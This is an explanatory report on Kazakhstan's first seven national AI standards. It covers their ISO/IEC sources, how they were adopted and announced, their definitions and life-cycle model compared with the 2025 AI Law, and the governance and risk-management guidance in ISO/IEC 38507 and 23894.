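# Kazakhstan's national standards for artificial intelligence

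## What did Kazakhstan approve, and why?

Kazakhstan has approved seven national standards for artificial intelligence (AI), its first in the field. They draw on documents from two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC. The government presents the standards as a step toward carrying out its Concept for the Development of Artificial Intelligence for 2024–2029 (the AI Concept), a strategy from July 2024. The announced subjects include general concepts, system architecture, risk management, big data analysis and the protection of user privacy. The announcement gives a number for only one of the seven, ST RK ISO/IEC 5339, and no date of approval or entry into force for any of them.

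### Standards, laws and the bodies behind them

A standard is a document that sets out an agreed way of doing something, such as defining a term, measuring a property or checking a product before its release. Standards for software and management specify procedures, much as those for screw threads and plug sockets specify dimensions. A guidance standard only makes recommendations, so it has no requirements for an auditor to check. A requirements standard states what an organisation "shall" do, so an independent body can inspect the organisation and confirm in writing that it complies, a process called certification.

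Kazakhstan's law *On standardization* (2018), the basis of the country's standards system, defines a national standard as a document that the authorised state body approves and that a wide range of users can obtain. A standard may set terms and definitions, test methods or requirements for management systems, among other things. Its number begins with ST RK.

Under the 2018 act, standards are voluntary unless legislation provides otherwise. The Parliament of Kazakhstan's *Выступление по законопроекту «О стандартизации»*, a speech on the standardization bill, explains why. The treaty of the Eurasian Economic Union, the trade bloc to which Kazakhstan and Russia belong, limits technical regulation to mandatory requirements for products. The World Trade Organization, which Kazakhstan joined in 2015, counts differences between national standards among the main barriers to trade. The speech therefore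 called for putting binding requirements in technical regulations, keeping standards as recommendations, and making national standards mostly match international ones. The binding rules for AI are in a separate statute, the Republic of Kazakhstan's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

The international texts come from two organizations in Geneva. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a federation of national standards bodies, and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) does similar work for electrical and electronic technology. They run a joint committee on information technology, JTC 1, whose subcommittee 42 (SC 42) writes international AI standards. ISO's catalogue lists SC 42 as the committee behind ISO/IEC 22989, the standard vocabulary of AI, and shows two amendments in preparation. A country that adopts an ISO/IEC standard adopts one version of it,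 which becomes outdated when the standard is amended unless the country adopts the amendments too.

The Committee for Technical Regulation and Metrology (the Committee), part of Kazakhstan's Ministry of Trade and Integration, approves standards through orders signed by its chair. For example, an order of 25 September 2025 approved two standards on cryptography, according to the website of Astana Hub, the country's main technology park.

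The Kazakhstan Institute of Standardization and Metrology, or KazStandard, does much of the work before the signature. Its *Participation of Kazakhstani experts in the TC/PC ISO IEC CEN/CENELEC MGS* shows the institute under the Committee, and its textbook, *Основы стандартизации* by Мухамбетов, Кулешова and colleagues (2023), has the words "national standardization body" on the cover. By law, the national standardization body prepares the yearly plan, examines drafts, registers finished standards and keeps the state collection of them.

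Astana TV's *ЕАЭО шеңберінде 53 техникалық регламент қабылданды* (2026) reports that the Committee's acting chair, Bauyrzhan Kasymov, said in July 2026 that that collection held about 76,000 documents and the year's plan provided for 57 new standards. His examples were electric vehicle charging stations, refrigerated freight, organic products and factories for prefabricated housing. Seven AI standards equal roughly an eighth of that yearly number, a sizeable batch for one technology.

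### From an ISO text to an ST RK number

Ministries, the National Chamber of Entrepreneurs, business associations and technical committees (voluntary groups of specialists, one for each field) can propose subjects for the annual national standardization plan. Any interested party may also start drafting a standard without waiting for the plan.

The drafter then prepares the text. The drafting rules, in Adilet's *Об утверждении Правил разработки, согласования, экспертизы, утверждения, регистрации, учета, изменения, пересмотра, отмены*, call for versions in Kazakh and Russian. When the source is an ISO/IEC standard, much of the work is translation, which is hard for AI standards because many English AI terms have no settled Kazakh equivalent.

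KazStandard posts the draft on its website, and the public has sixty calendar days to comment. During the same period, the technical committee for the field must discuss the draft. If no such committee exists, KazStandard handles the discussion. The drafter then submits the text to KazStandard for examination. The Committee can approve it only after the participants have reached consensus, unless the standard affects safety, in which case the Committee decides in consultation with the state agency concerned. The standard must then be registered.

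*On approval of the Rules for application of international, regional standards* (2018), issued by Kazakhstan's Ministry for Investment and Development, sets out two methods of adoption, which differ in how far the Kazakh text may depart from its source. Under "confirmation", the Committee publishes an order that gives the international text national status without changing its content or designation. Under "reissue", the drafter changes the structure or content to fit Kazakh legislation or the country's geography and technology. These methods correspond closely to what standards bodies elsewhere call identical and modified adoption.

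Estonia and Russia appear to have adopted ISO/IEC 22989 in different ways, Estonia without changes and Russia with modifications. Estonia's national body, EVS (2023), lists the standard as EVS-EN ISO/IEC 22989:2023, keeping the international number and title, as expected in an identical adoption. It took effect on 17 July 2023, although EVS expected the Estonian translation only in April 2026. Russia gave its standard a Russian number. The entry in Gostinfo's *ГОСТ Р 71476-2024* (2024) records ISO/IEC 22989:2022 as the basis and cites another Russian standard among the normative references, which suggests a modified adoption. A company working in both countries may therefore find two versions of the same vocabulary and have to check whether the definitions still agree.

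A Kazakh standard's number can also suggest how it was adopted. The Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan has approved new national standards for data protection and digital security* lists four other standards that the Committee approved in 2025. Two of them, ST RK 1073-2025 and ST RK 4009-2025, concern the country's own cryptography and have purely national numbers. The other two, ST RK ISO/IEC 15408-4-2025 and ST RK ISO/IEC 15408-5-2025, keep the international number between the national prefix and the year of approval. ST RK ISO/IEC 5339 also keeps the international number, which suggests an identical adoption, but the announcement omits the year and does not describe the method of adoption.

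The rules also let Kazakh organisations apply an ISO/IEC standard directly, without national adoption. A company notifies KazStandard, which has ten working days to consider the notice, and then works from the original text. If the company wants to show outsiders that it complies, it must add an official translation into Kazakh or Russian. National adoption spares each user these steps and gives ministries a Kazakh document to cite.

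### October 2025 and February 2026

The press first reported on the seven standards while they were still being developed. Zhanna Yessenbekova, then chair of the Committee, spoke at "Central Asia and ISO", a regional meeting in Astana attended by ISO's secretary-general, Sergio Mujica. The Caspian Post's *Kazakhstan Advances AI Governance with Seven New National Standards* quotes her as saying that the country was "already developing" seven AI standards that year, based on ISO documents and covering terminology, risk management and system architecture. Mediabase's *Kazakhstan is developing seven national standards in artificial intelligence* (2025) dates the statement to 17 October.

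Nine days later, on 26 October, the national news agency Kazinform reported the standards as adopted in *Kazakhstan Adopts National Standards in AI* (2025), citing the trade ministry's press service. The article's wording is looser than its headline. Kazinform wrote that Kazakhstan "drew up" seven standards and that their adoption is a key step for the AI Concept.

The ordinary procedure includes a sixty-day comment period, which could not have fit into nine days. If the standards went through that procedure and the Committee had approved them by 26 October, public comment must have ended well before Yessenbekova spoke, leaving little to do except sign. Alternatively, the ministry's press office may have announced finished drafts before the approval orders were issued. Only the orders could show which happened, and none has been found for any of the seven standards.

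February 2026 also appears as the date of the trade ministry's announcement, but no separate text from that month has been found either. The official text, the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan has approved national standards for artificial intelligence*, is an undated page, and most of it repeats what Kazinform reported in October. Both describe seven standards with uniform rules for developers, businesses and government agencies, and name ISO/IEC 5339 as an example. They also mention a standard that deals with privacy, possible certification, and a planned testing centre with an AI Standards Hub.

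The ministry's page adds little, whenever it was posted. On it, the ministry calls the standards the country's first in AI, names some of the participants in the drafting, and adds big data analysis to the subjects covered. It also says the standards cover the key stages of the AI life cycle, which runs from the first idea for a system through design, testing and use to its retirement. The ministry writes that the standards "could" form a basis for certifying organisations, whereas Kazinform wrote in October that they "will". Both are English versions of official statements, and the difference may come from the translation. Nothing on the page suggests a second set of standards, so the February date probably refers to the seven that Kazinform reported in October.

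### The list, as far as it goes

The table lists each announced subject and its most likely ISO/IEC source. Only the first row is confirmed. The others come from comparing the announced subjects with the titles of ISO/IEC standards, and the rows may not correspond one-to-one with the seven documents. The dates of approval and entry into force are missing for every row.

| Announced subject | Kazakh number | ISO/IEC source | Status of the match |
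|---|---|---|---|
| General principles for AI applications | ST RK ISO/IEC 5339 (year not announced) | ISO/IEC 5339, guidance for AI applications | Confirmed by the announcement |
| General concepts and terminology | Not announced | ISO/IEC 22989, concepts and terminology | Inference, strong |
| Risk management | Not announced | ISO/IEC 23894, guidance on AI risk management | Inference, fairly strong |
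| System architecture | Not announced | ISO/IEC 23053, framework for AI systems that use machine learning | Inference, weak |
| Big data analysis | Not announced | ISO/IEC 24668, process management for big data analytics | Inference, moderate |
| User privacy | Not announced | None proposed | Open |
| Seventh standard | Not announced | None proposed | Open |

Terminology is the easiest subject to match, because Yessenbekova named it and ISO/IEC 22989 is SC 42's general vocabulary. SC 42 also has an obvious candidate for risk management. Architecture is harder to match because the Committee could have drawn on either of two SC 42 publications. ISO/IEC 23053 describes the parts of a machine-learning system and how they fit together, but the ISO/IEC 20547 series includes a reference architecture for big data, and that title is closer to the announced word, "architecture".

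Privacy may not have its own standard. The Government of Kazakhstan says only that one of the standards mentions the need to protect privacy, which could describe a general standard with a passage on personal data. If so, the government has not announced the subjects of two of the seven standards.

The official list does not include organisational governance, although press headlines use the word "governance". The announcement also does not mention ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard that sets requirements for managing AI within an organisation. That standard would be a natural choice for a country that wants to certify companies. It may be among the unnamed documents, but no public statement supports that.

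The missing details should be publicly available, because Kazakhstan's standardization law requires KazStandard to publish the name and scope of every national standard, along with the date and number of the decision that approved it. KazStandard distributes the full text of most national standards free of charge, but the law exempts those adopted from international sources, which are subject to copyright. Readers will therefore probably have to pay for the full texts of the seven standards.

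The press also uses "AI standards" for two other documents. One is the 2025–2029 framework for AI in schools and colleges. The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Establishes National Standards for Artificial Intelligence in Education* reports that the education and digital development ministers approved it by joint order. The other is the energy ministry's 2026 professional standard. Qazaq Green's *Kazakhstan approves professional standard for digitalization and AI in energy* reports that this standard comes under the law on professional qualifications and sets requirements for people who work in the sector.

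### The gap that the standards fill

The official reason for the seven standards is the AI Concept. It stems from an instruction President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev gave on 7 February 2024, according to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Concept for Artificial Intelligence Development for 2024-2029 adopted by Government*. On 16 July, Interfax's *Kazakh govt adopts AI Development Concept until 2029* (2024) reported that the cabinet had adopted the Concept at a session. The formal resolution, No. 592, is dated 24 July.

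The full text, available in Japanese translation as the Government of Kazakhstan's *2024～2029年の人工知能（AI）開発コンセプト* (2024), lists four gaps in the country's rules. Kazakh law had no direct definition of AI and no ethical norms for using it. It did not settle what the state should regulate, or who held which powers, rights and duties. The country also had no technical regulations or national standards for AI products and technologies. Complaints from businesses included uncertainty over copyright, access to training data and who is responsible for a decision that follows an AI system's recommendation.

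One principle in the same document is "adaptive regulation", which it sums up as technology first and regulation afterwards. The document argues that light regulation gives countries a technological advantage and that states should tighten their rules as the technology develops. But it says lawmakers must respond quickly where ethical conflicts arise or where experience with AI shows a need for rules.

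Voluntary standards suit that position well. They give developers and buyers a common vocabulary and a recommended procedure, and a start-up that ignores them breaks no law. The AI Concept does not make this argument, but its chapter on regulation calls for national standards and technical regulations with a minimum set of technical requirements for AI products, so that they reach a basic level of quality, accuracy and safety.

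The announced subjects serve a less demanding aim than that. A vocabulary, a description of system architecture and general guidance on applications could provide a basis for writing product requirements later, but they do not specify how accurate a diagnostic model must be or how an inspector should test it. If the inferred matches are right, the seven standards address the complaint that Kazakhstan had no AI standards, but most of the work on minimum product requirements remains.

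The action plan attached to the AI Concept also contains less on standards than the official account suggests. Only one of its forty items, item 36, concerns them. It calls for a yearly report analysing international AI standards by sector of the economy, to be prepared by the digital development ministry, the central state bodies and a government support centre for digital services. Although item 33 requires an AI law by December 2025, no item orders anyone to draft or adopt a national standard. None of the plan's eight numerical targets is for the number of standards. The target for the regulatory strand is to raise the share of AI start-ups that succeed from 1% in 2024 to 25% in 2029.

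The AI Concept also does not name the trade ministry among the bodies responsible for carrying it out. The ministry could take part in item 36 as one of the "central state bodies", but its authority to approve standards comes from the standardization law. The seven standards are best understood as the trade ministry's contribution to a strategy that another ministry leads. They fit the strategy's aims, but none of its deadlines required them.

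The trade ministry gave its own reasons in the announcement, saying that certification would let Kazakh companies show that they meet international requirements and would raise trust among partners at home and abroad. The AI Concept sets a related target of increasing AI service exports from $700 million in 2024 to $1.8 billion in 2029. Kazakhstan's standing within ISO may also have been a factor. At the October meeting where Yessenbekova described the seven drafts, officials also announced that a Kazakh representative would become ISO's regional manager for Russian-speaking countries in Europe and Central Asia.

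The Government of Kazakhstan credits government agencies, IT communities and scientific organisations with writing the standards, but names only two participants, the Internet Association of Kazakhstan and National Information Technologies JSC, the company that operates the country's e-government infrastructure. Under the AI Concept's action plan, the same company shares the work on state datasets, the national supercomputer and a Kazakh language model, so it helped draft standards for the kind of system it builds and runs. Standardization usually works this way because the people who know a technology are mostly the people who make it, and the public comment period exists partly to let others object. The government did not say in its announcement how many comments the seven drafts received, or from whom.

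## How do the standards describe an AI system and its life cycle?

ST RK ISO/IEC 5339, the only confirmed standard in the set, is a guide of about thirty pages for people who make, use or are affected by AI products. Two other standards may belong to the set, but Kazakhstan has not confirmed either. ISO/IEC 22989 defines AI vocabulary and divides the life of an AI system into stages. ISO/IEC 23053 covers machine learning, which fits software to data instead of having people write every rule by hand.

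### Guidance for AI applications

According to the introduction to ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for AI applications* (2024), detailed standards can serve engineers, while this one gives a "macro-level" view to help a wider group communicate about an AI application. Here, an AI application means the use of AI among particular stakeholders to deliver an intended result. One language model can therefore be part of many applications, such as a homework tutor and a legal search tool, each with its own stakeholders.

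The document groups those stakeholders under three perspectives. "Make" covers the AI producer, the developers, the data providers and the AI application provider, which puts the product into service. "Use" covers the AI customer, which orders the application, and the AI user, who works with it. "Impact" covers regulators, policy makers and the wider community. Makers get about three pages of guidance and everyone else about two, so a school or hospital that only buys AI will find less guidance than a software company will.

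CMS's *New International Standard for AI Application, Development and Use (ISO/IEC 5339:2024)*, a law firm's summary, lists the characteristics of an AI application that stakeholders should consider. The functional characteristics are that the application acquires information, uses a model's output to support decisions or predictions, and keeps improving through interaction. The non-functional ones include trustworthiness, security, privacy, explainability, ethical concerns and risk management. Many chatbots stay the same between updates instead of improving as people use them, so a buyer needs to know whether the supplier retrains the model, how often and on whose data.

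A series of tables links each role to stages of the life cycle. CMS reports that producers must consider the application's characteristics at every stage, while application providers and regulators can concentrate on deployment, operation and monitoring. A producer would therefore consider privacy when choosing training data and again once the product is in use, while a regulator would usually first see the product when it is finished.

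The main practical content is a minimum list of questions for each role. The producer's list covers who the customers and users are, which algorithm the model is based on, where the data came from, what could go wrong and what the organisation is doing about it. It also covers where the developers and data sources are located and whether the application will run on the customer's own machines or in the cloud. CMS notes that developers may benefit from working through the regulator's questions before a regulator raises them. There is no passing standard for the answers, so a company could answer every question and still have a poor product.

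The Government of Kazakhstan describes ISO/IEC 5339 as covering everything from conversational systems like ChatGPT to industrial and medical products. This description of its scope is accurate, but CMS points out that the standard does not specifically address generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. Its questions apply to chatbots as well as crop-monitoring systems, but it gives no advice specific to chatbots.

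### What counts as an AI system

ISO/IEC 5339 relies on the definitions in ISO/IEC 22989, so a Kazakh reader who had only ISO/IEC 5339 would have to look up its basic terms in a foreign document. This makes it more likely that ISO/IEC 22989, the vocabulary standard, is among the seven.

SIST's *Information technology* (2023), the Slovenian edition of ISO/IEC 22989, defines an AI system as an "engineered system that generates outputs such as content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions" for objectives that people have set. The definition applies regardless of technique, so it includes both expert systems, which apply knowledge from human specialists, and systems that learn from data. The standard uses "artificial intelligence" to mean the discipline of researching and developing such systems.

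Kazakhstan's Law on Artificial Intelligence of 17 November 2025 (the AI Law) uses different definitions. Article 1 defines AI as a "functional ability to imitate cognitive functions characteristic of humans", with results that match or surpass those of human intellectual work. It defines an AI system as an information technology object that runs on one or more AI models, and a model as a software product for specialised tasks that can adapt to changing conditions and learn from experience.

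The biggest practical difference between the standard's definition and the law's concerns the ability to learn. A hospital program that warns of dangerous drug combinations by applying rules that pharmacists wrote can count as an AI system under ISO/IEC 22989, because it is an expert system. It probably does not count under the AI Law, because it cannot learn. An organisation that lists its AI systems by the standard's definition will therefore tend to get a longer list than the law requires, and will have to mark which entries carry legal duties. A contract that refers to "AI systems" should state which definition it uses.

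Many large language models do not learn from the conversations they process, but they probably still count as learning from experience under the legal wording. The AI Law's definition of training includes the data processing that first forms a model's abilities, so a stricter reading, in which these models no longer learn from experience, is unlikely. ISO/IEC 22989 avoids the problem by treating continuous learning, meaning further training during operation, as optional.

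The standard and the AI Law also define autonomy differently. In the SIST edition, an autonomous system can change its own goal or intended domain of use without outside control. Under the AI Law, a highly autonomous system is one whose decisions people cannot correct or cancel. If people could not reverse a system's rejections of loan applications, it would be highly autonomous under the law but only automated under the standard, unless it could also change its own goal or domain of use.

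This comparison may need revision. A law of 24 June 2026 amends the definition of an AI system in Article 1 and the responsible ministry's power to set criteria for deciding which information technology objects are AI systems. The changes take effect sixty days after publication. Anyone classifying a product should use the amended text and the ministry's criteria. Either could narrow or widen the gap with the standard.

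### The parts of a machine-learning system

ISO/IEC 23053, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Using Machine Learning (ML)* (2022), divides a machine-learning system into a task, a model, data and tools. The task is the type of problem, such as classification (choosing a category) or regression (estimating a number). Training produces the model, which then turns new inputs into outputs. The tools include learning algorithms and ways of optimising them, methods for preparing data, and metrics for evaluating the result.

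Suppose a clinic wants software to sort patients' messages into urgent and routine, which is a classification task. The training data are old messages that nurses have labelled, and an algorithm adjusts the model until its labels largely agree with the nurses'. The developers then test the model on messages they kept out of training. In the document's terms, a model that does well on those messages generalises. An overfit model has matched its training data too closely and does badly on new data.

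The choice of metric matters as much as the choice of algorithm. If 50 of 1,000 test messages are urgent, a model that labels every message routine is right 95% of the time but misses every urgent one. Because ISO/IEC 23053 is a framework for describing systems, it gives developers and buyers common names for metrics but leaves them to decide what score is good enough.

The document also describes a pipeline in which developers acquire data, prepare them, build the model, verify and validate it, deploy it and operate it. A chatbot fits this scheme less well than a message sorter does. Regression, classification, clustering, anomaly detection and dimensionality reduction have their own headings, but writing text has to go under "other tasks". A company that builds on another company's language model also starts near the end of the pipeline, because the other company has already collected the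 data and trained the model.

### From first idea to retirement

ISO/IEC 22989 divides an AI system's whole life into eight stages, including the decisions made before anyone collects data and the work done after the product goes into service. ISO refers readers to a separate standard, ISO/IEC 5338, for the processes within those stages. The inputs and outputs in the table illustrate each stage and are not the standard's own wording.

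| Stage | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Inception | A problem, a budget, legal limits | Objectives, requirements, a decision to proceed |
| Design and development | Requirements, data, existing models | A working system and its documentation |
| Verification and validation | The system, test data, acceptance criteria | Test results, a decision to release or rework |
| Deployment | The approved version, user instructions | A system in service |
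| Operation and monitoring | Live inputs, complaints, performance records | Outputs for users, repairs, reports of faults |
| Continuous validation | Fresh test data | Evidence that performance is holding up or declining |
| Re-evaluation | Monitoring results, new needs or laws | A decision to continue, change or stop |
| Retirement | A decision to stop, stored data | A closed system, deleted or archived records |

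Verification checks whether the system meets its requirements, and validation checks whether it serves its purpose. The later stages matter more for AI than for most software because a model's performance can decline without any change to its code. *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system life cycle processes* (ISO/IEC 5338) therefore includes monitoring for measurable decay and for the need to retrain.

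### A clinic's chatbot in Almaty

In a hypothetical example, a private clinic in Almaty buys a chatbot to answer patients' questions in Kazakh and Russian and book appointments. A software company in Astana built the chatbot on a large language model, which a company abroad runs and rents out over the internet. The table gives each party's role under ISO/IEC 22989 and its likely position under the AI Law as enacted in 2025.

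| Party | Role under ISO/IEC 22989 | Likely position under the AI Law |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign model company | AI producer and AI provider | Maker of the model; duties for this chatbot unclear |
| Astana software company | AI producer and AI provider | Owner of the system |
| Clinic | AI customer | User, possibly also holder |
| Receptionist who checks bookings | AI user | User |
| Patient who writes to the chatbot | AI user and AI subject | User |
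| Relative whose symptoms the patient describes | AI subject | No defined role |

Several parties have two roles. The AI governance company Holistic AI notes that the standard allows this. Schellman, a firm that audits AI management systems, expects most of its clients to be AI providers but says some may be producers too. The standard and the AI Law treat the relative in the last row differently. "AI subject" is the standard's term for a person whom a system affects, and Pivot Point Security (2025), a consultancy, lists "data subject" as one variety. The AI Law gives its rights to explanation and information to users, whom it defines as people using the system for a function or task, so the relative, who has not used the system, is not covered.

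At inception, the clinic's manager decides that the chatbot should shorten telephone queues, must not diagnose anyone and must pass emergencies to a nurse. By then the foreign company has trained its model, with no particular clinic in mind. During design and development, the Astana company writes the chatbot's standing instructions and connects it to the clinic's price list and doctors' schedules, which makes the clinic a data provider. The Astana company can choose among models, but it usually cannot inspect the data used to train them.

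For verification, testers check that a request for Tuesday morning produces a booking on Tuesday morning. Validation takes longer because real patients misspell words, mix Kazakh with Russian and mention chest pain while asking about parking. The model company's test scores may be a poor guide to how the system handles such messages, so nurses should write test cases themselves and agree with the supplier on which failures would block release.

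At deployment, the chatbot goes on the clinic's website. Under the AI Law, patients must be told that the service uses AI, and the system's owner or holder must let them read the user agreement first. During operation, staff read a sample of conversations and report mistakes. The Astana company can correct a wrong price the same day, but if the model itself misreads Kazakh medical terms, the company can only work around the fault or report it abroad.

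Continuous validation means rerunning the nurses' test cases at intervals, and always after the foreign company changes its model. The company may change the model without asking the clinic, which would then be using a different system from the one it tested. The clinic re-evaluates the system when circumstances or plans change. For example, if the manager wants the chatbot to handle repeat prescriptions, the project should return to inception because the new purpose brings new dangers. At retirement, the clinic closes the service, moves open bookings to another system and decides what happens to the stored conversations. The foreign company could also force retirement by withdrawing the model.

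The life cycle model in ISO/IEC 22989 fits the clinic's case poorly because it describes one system, while the clinic depends on two life cycles that different companies control. The producer's questions in ISO/IEC 5339 reveal this problem by covering where developers and data are located, but they give a buyer no way to get the answers. The clause on jurisdictional issues in ISO/IEC 22989 is about a page long at most.

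The AI Law leaves a similar gap. Owners, holders and users must keep continuous control of a system at every stage, as far as their role allows. More specific duties, such as keeping documentation and supporting users, fall on owners and holders of AI systems, but the foreign company owns a model rather than a system. Another provision makes everyone involved in creating and operating a system responsible according to their role. This could include the model's maker, but the Astana company is much easier to reach. The Astana company should therefore try to secure test results, documentation and advance notice of changes in its contract with the model company, and the clinic should seek the same from the Astana company. A small buyer may have to accept the foreign company's standard terms or, if they are too weak, choose a different model.

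### A vocabulary from before ChatGPT

ISO published ISO/IEC 22989 in July 2022, four months before ChatGPT appeared. The standard covers generative systems in principle, because its definition of an AI system includes "content" among the outputs and it treats creating synthetic images as a kind of prediction. However, it lacks most of the terms people now use for such systems.

Amendment 1 would supply the missing terms. The draft, which SIST (2025) circulated in Slovenia, adds seventeen entries, including generative AI, large language model, token and prompt. A foundation model is one that developers can use for, or readily adapt to, a wide range of tasks. The draft also describes retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up relevant text before it answers, as the clinic's chatbot does with its price list. With these terms, the clinic could specify in its contract which foundation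 model the chatbot uses and who may change the prompt. The draft leaves the clause on stakeholder roles unchanged, so it would not clarify the position of a model maker abroad.

National bodies voted on the draft amendment between 25 August and 17 November 2025. In June 2026, ISO's catalogue (ISO, 2022) still listed it as under development, and SIST's *Information technology* (2026), a Slovenian reissue dated 1 July, contained the 2022 text. A second amendment is at an earlier stage. DIN's *Information technology*, the German standards body's project entry, lists its start date as 26 October 2025.

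A Kazakh adoption of ISO/IEC 22989 would not automatically include either amendment, because ISO sells amendments separately from the standard. Slovenia, for example, adopts the European edition unchanged but opened a separate public enquiry for Amendment 1, under its own document number.

The standards cite ISO/IEC 22989 in different ways. ISO/IEC 23053 cites it without a year, which means the latest edition with any amendments. ISO/IEC 5339 cites the 2022 edition, and under the rule printed in that document, only the cited edition applies. Even after Amendment 1 comes out, its definitions of "prompt" and "large language model" would not automatically become part of ISO/IEC 5339, the standard that Kazakhstan's government illustrates with ChatGPT. Until SC 42 revises that reference, Kazakh buyers and suppliers who want to use the new definitions will have to write them into their contracts.

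## How do they tell an organisation to govern AI and manage its risks?

ISO/IEC 23894, SC 42's guide to managing AI risk, is probably one of the seven standards, though the Government of Kazakhstan has not confirmed this. CEN-CENELEC approved the text unchanged for Europe in February 2024 as *EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024* (2024). Azerbaijan's standards body, AZSTAND, prepared an identical edition, *AZS ISO/IEC 23894:2024* (2024), but the approval date and decision number are blank in the published copy.

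ISO/IEC 38507, which covers the duties of an organisation's governing body, is much less likely to be one of the national standards, because the official list of subjects does not include governance. But ISO/IEC 23894 refers readers to it for the governing body's role in managing risk, so a Kazakh organisation that follows ISO/IEC 23894 will come across it even if Kazakhstan has not adopted it. Both give guidance rather than requirements, unlike ISO/IEC 42001.

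### What the board decides

The governing body is the board of directors in a company, or the equivalent in a ministry, university or charity. Earlier standards for governing information technology relied on managers to regulate themselves, according to *Governance of AI by organisations* by the law firm CMS. CMS explains that views on the ethics of AI vary with each country's economy and culture, so organisations needed a framework for establishing trust in their management.

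ISO/IEC 38507 (ISO/IEC, 2022) is for organisations of any size and defines "use of AI" as developing or applying an AI system at any stage of its life cycle. It therefore applies to the board of a bank that buys a loan-scoring model and to the board of the company that built it.

The board sets the organisation's purpose, approves its strategy and gives general direction on AI. It also sets the risk appetite, which is the amount and type of risk the organisation is willing to take on or keep, and decides how far automation should go. For example, a bank's model could advise a loan officer, or it could refuse applicants with no person involved. ISO/IEC treats the move from advising to acting as a major consideration for the board.

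Managers can choose the specific AI system as long as they follow the board's direction. CEN-CENELEC explains that the board also delegates identifying, assessing and treating risks. Senior managers should then name the people with authority to deal with AI risks and those responsible for the procedures.

The board stays accountable for everything the organisation does, including decisions it makes through AI, and ISO/IEC says this accountability "cannot be delegated". If a bank's model wrongly refuses a loan, the directors should take responsibility for using the model instead of blaming it. ISO/IEC also warns them against crediting AI systems with human abilities such as judging or moralising. Directors who allowed poor training or oversight can face a penalty, removal from office or legal action. In Kazakhstan, any such consequence would have to come from the law or the company's own rules,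 because a guidance standard creates no liability.

Controls that work for employees may fail when software takes over their tasks. ISO/IEC gives the example of an instruction to "defer credit repayment until after the holidays". A bank employee would understand it from context, but an AI system would need more precise terms. Some systems also keep learning after launch, so the model the board approved in January may behave differently by December. ISO/IEC therefore suggests raising the board's questions at "gates" in the life cycle, reviewing AI more often and being willing to change or abandon a project.

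ISO/IEC lists factors that determine how much oversight a system needs, including its purpose, the type of AI, the new risks and the organisation's role, but leaves the board to weigh them. A company with two directors and one chatbot will therefore have to decide for itself how much of the guidance is worth the effort.

### The risk process, step by step

ISO/IEC 23894 builds on ISO 31000, the 2018 general guide to risk management, and has the same clause structure. Many of its clauses are a single sentence stating that the guidance in ISO 31000 applies, so an organisation needs both documents. Azerbaijan's edition refers to national versions of ISO 31000 and of the AI vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989. A Kazakh edition would depend on the same two texts.

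This family of standards defines risk as the effect, good or bad, of uncertainty on objectives. According to CEN-CENELEC's text, other standards, such as those on safety, use the word only for possible harm, and the difference often causes confusion. For example, a bank's finance department may call rapid growth in lending a risk worth taking, while its lawyers use "risk" only for things that could go wrong.

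To establish the context, the organisation first lists every AI system it develops or uses and works out whom each one could affect, such as customers, suppliers, regulators and local communities. It considers whether a system could injure people, deny them an essential service or violate their rights. If AI is replacing an older system, the organisation can compare the risks and benefits of the two.

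The organisation also sets its risk criteria at this stage, before it assesses any risks. It will use these criteria to decide which risks are acceptable. AZSTAND advises organisations to determine the level of risk consistently and to check regularly whether their measurement methods still work. It also advises them to consider how much they know about AI and how well they can cope when something goes wrong. The guidance gives no figures for any of this.

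The organisation next identifies things of value that it could damage, sources of risk, possible events, existing safeguards and consequences. The things of value include data and models, as well as a customer's health or a community's access to education. To work out what might happen, the organisation can use incident reports on similar systems, scientific papers, field trials and interviews with experts. Under AZSTAND's text, it should pay particular attention to cases where one group benefits from a technology and another is harmed.

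In the analysis, the organisation estimates how likely and how serious each consequence is. It should assess the effects on the business, on individuals and on society separately. For individuals, it considers matters such as bias, safety and fundamental rights. For society, it considers the system's reach and whether the system could reinforce harm that some groups already suffer.

An organisation can express likelihood as a number or a word such as "rare". According to AZSTAND's text, it should estimate likelihood only where the estimate would help it choose a treatment, because decisions based on probabilities become unreliable when the estimates have large errors. Likelihood is hard to estimate for a new AI system because there is little record of its failures.

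Evaluation means comparing the results with the criteria to decide whether a risk is acceptable. The ISO/IEC 23894 clause on evaluation, like some of its others, only refers to ISO 31000, so it adds nothing specific to AI.

The organisation then treats the risks that need it, and AZSTAND lists seven options:

- avoid the risk by not starting, or by stopping, the activity
- take or increase the risk to pursue an opportunity
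- remove the source
- change the likelihood
- change the consequences
- share the risk, for example through a contract or insurance
- keep the risk after an informed decision

If no treatment reduces the harm enough, the organisation should weigh the remaining risk against the benefits. The clause does not specify whose benefits count. For a bank, much of the benefit may be its own profit, while some of the harm falls on applicants.

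Once the system is in service, the organisation monitors it and collects public information about similar products. If it finds a previously unknown risk, or one that is no longer acceptable, it returns to the assessment. Its records should identify the system, its intended use, the method, who did the assessment and when, and should let a reader trace each risk through the whole process.

### Where AI risks come from

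The standard's main AI-specific contribution is a list of seven sources of risk. The names in the table follow *ISO/IEC 23894:2023*, a summary by the American standards body ANSI, and the explanations condense AZSTAND's text.

| Source of risk | How it can cause trouble |
|---|---|
| Complexity of environment | Developers cannot foresee every situation, or cover every one in the training data, as with self-driving cars |
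| Lack of transparency and explainability | Nobody can tell why the system reached a decision or whether it would be right in other cases |
| Level of automation | The system hands control to a person who has too little time or is not paying attention |
| Machine learning | The data are poor, unrepresentative or tampered with, or the system changes its behaviour as it learns |
| System hardware issues | Memory fails, a network slows down, or a model moves to a less powerful machine |
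| System life cycle issues | Developers test an update badly, support ends, or an organisation uses the system for a new purpose |
| Technology readiness | A new technology has unknown faults, while a mature one makes people complacent |

AZSTAND gives an example of the danger of using AI for a new purpose. If the police use software designed to recognise faces in social network photographs to look for suspects in surveillance footage, it needs to be much more accurate than its designers planned. The opposite of a listed problem can also be a problem. Too much transparency, for example, can expose personal data, trade secrets or security weaknesses.

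A separate annex lists eleven objectives that these sources can threaten, including fairness, privacy, robustness, safety and accountability. For example, unrepresentative data is a source of risk, and fairness is one of the objectives it endangers.

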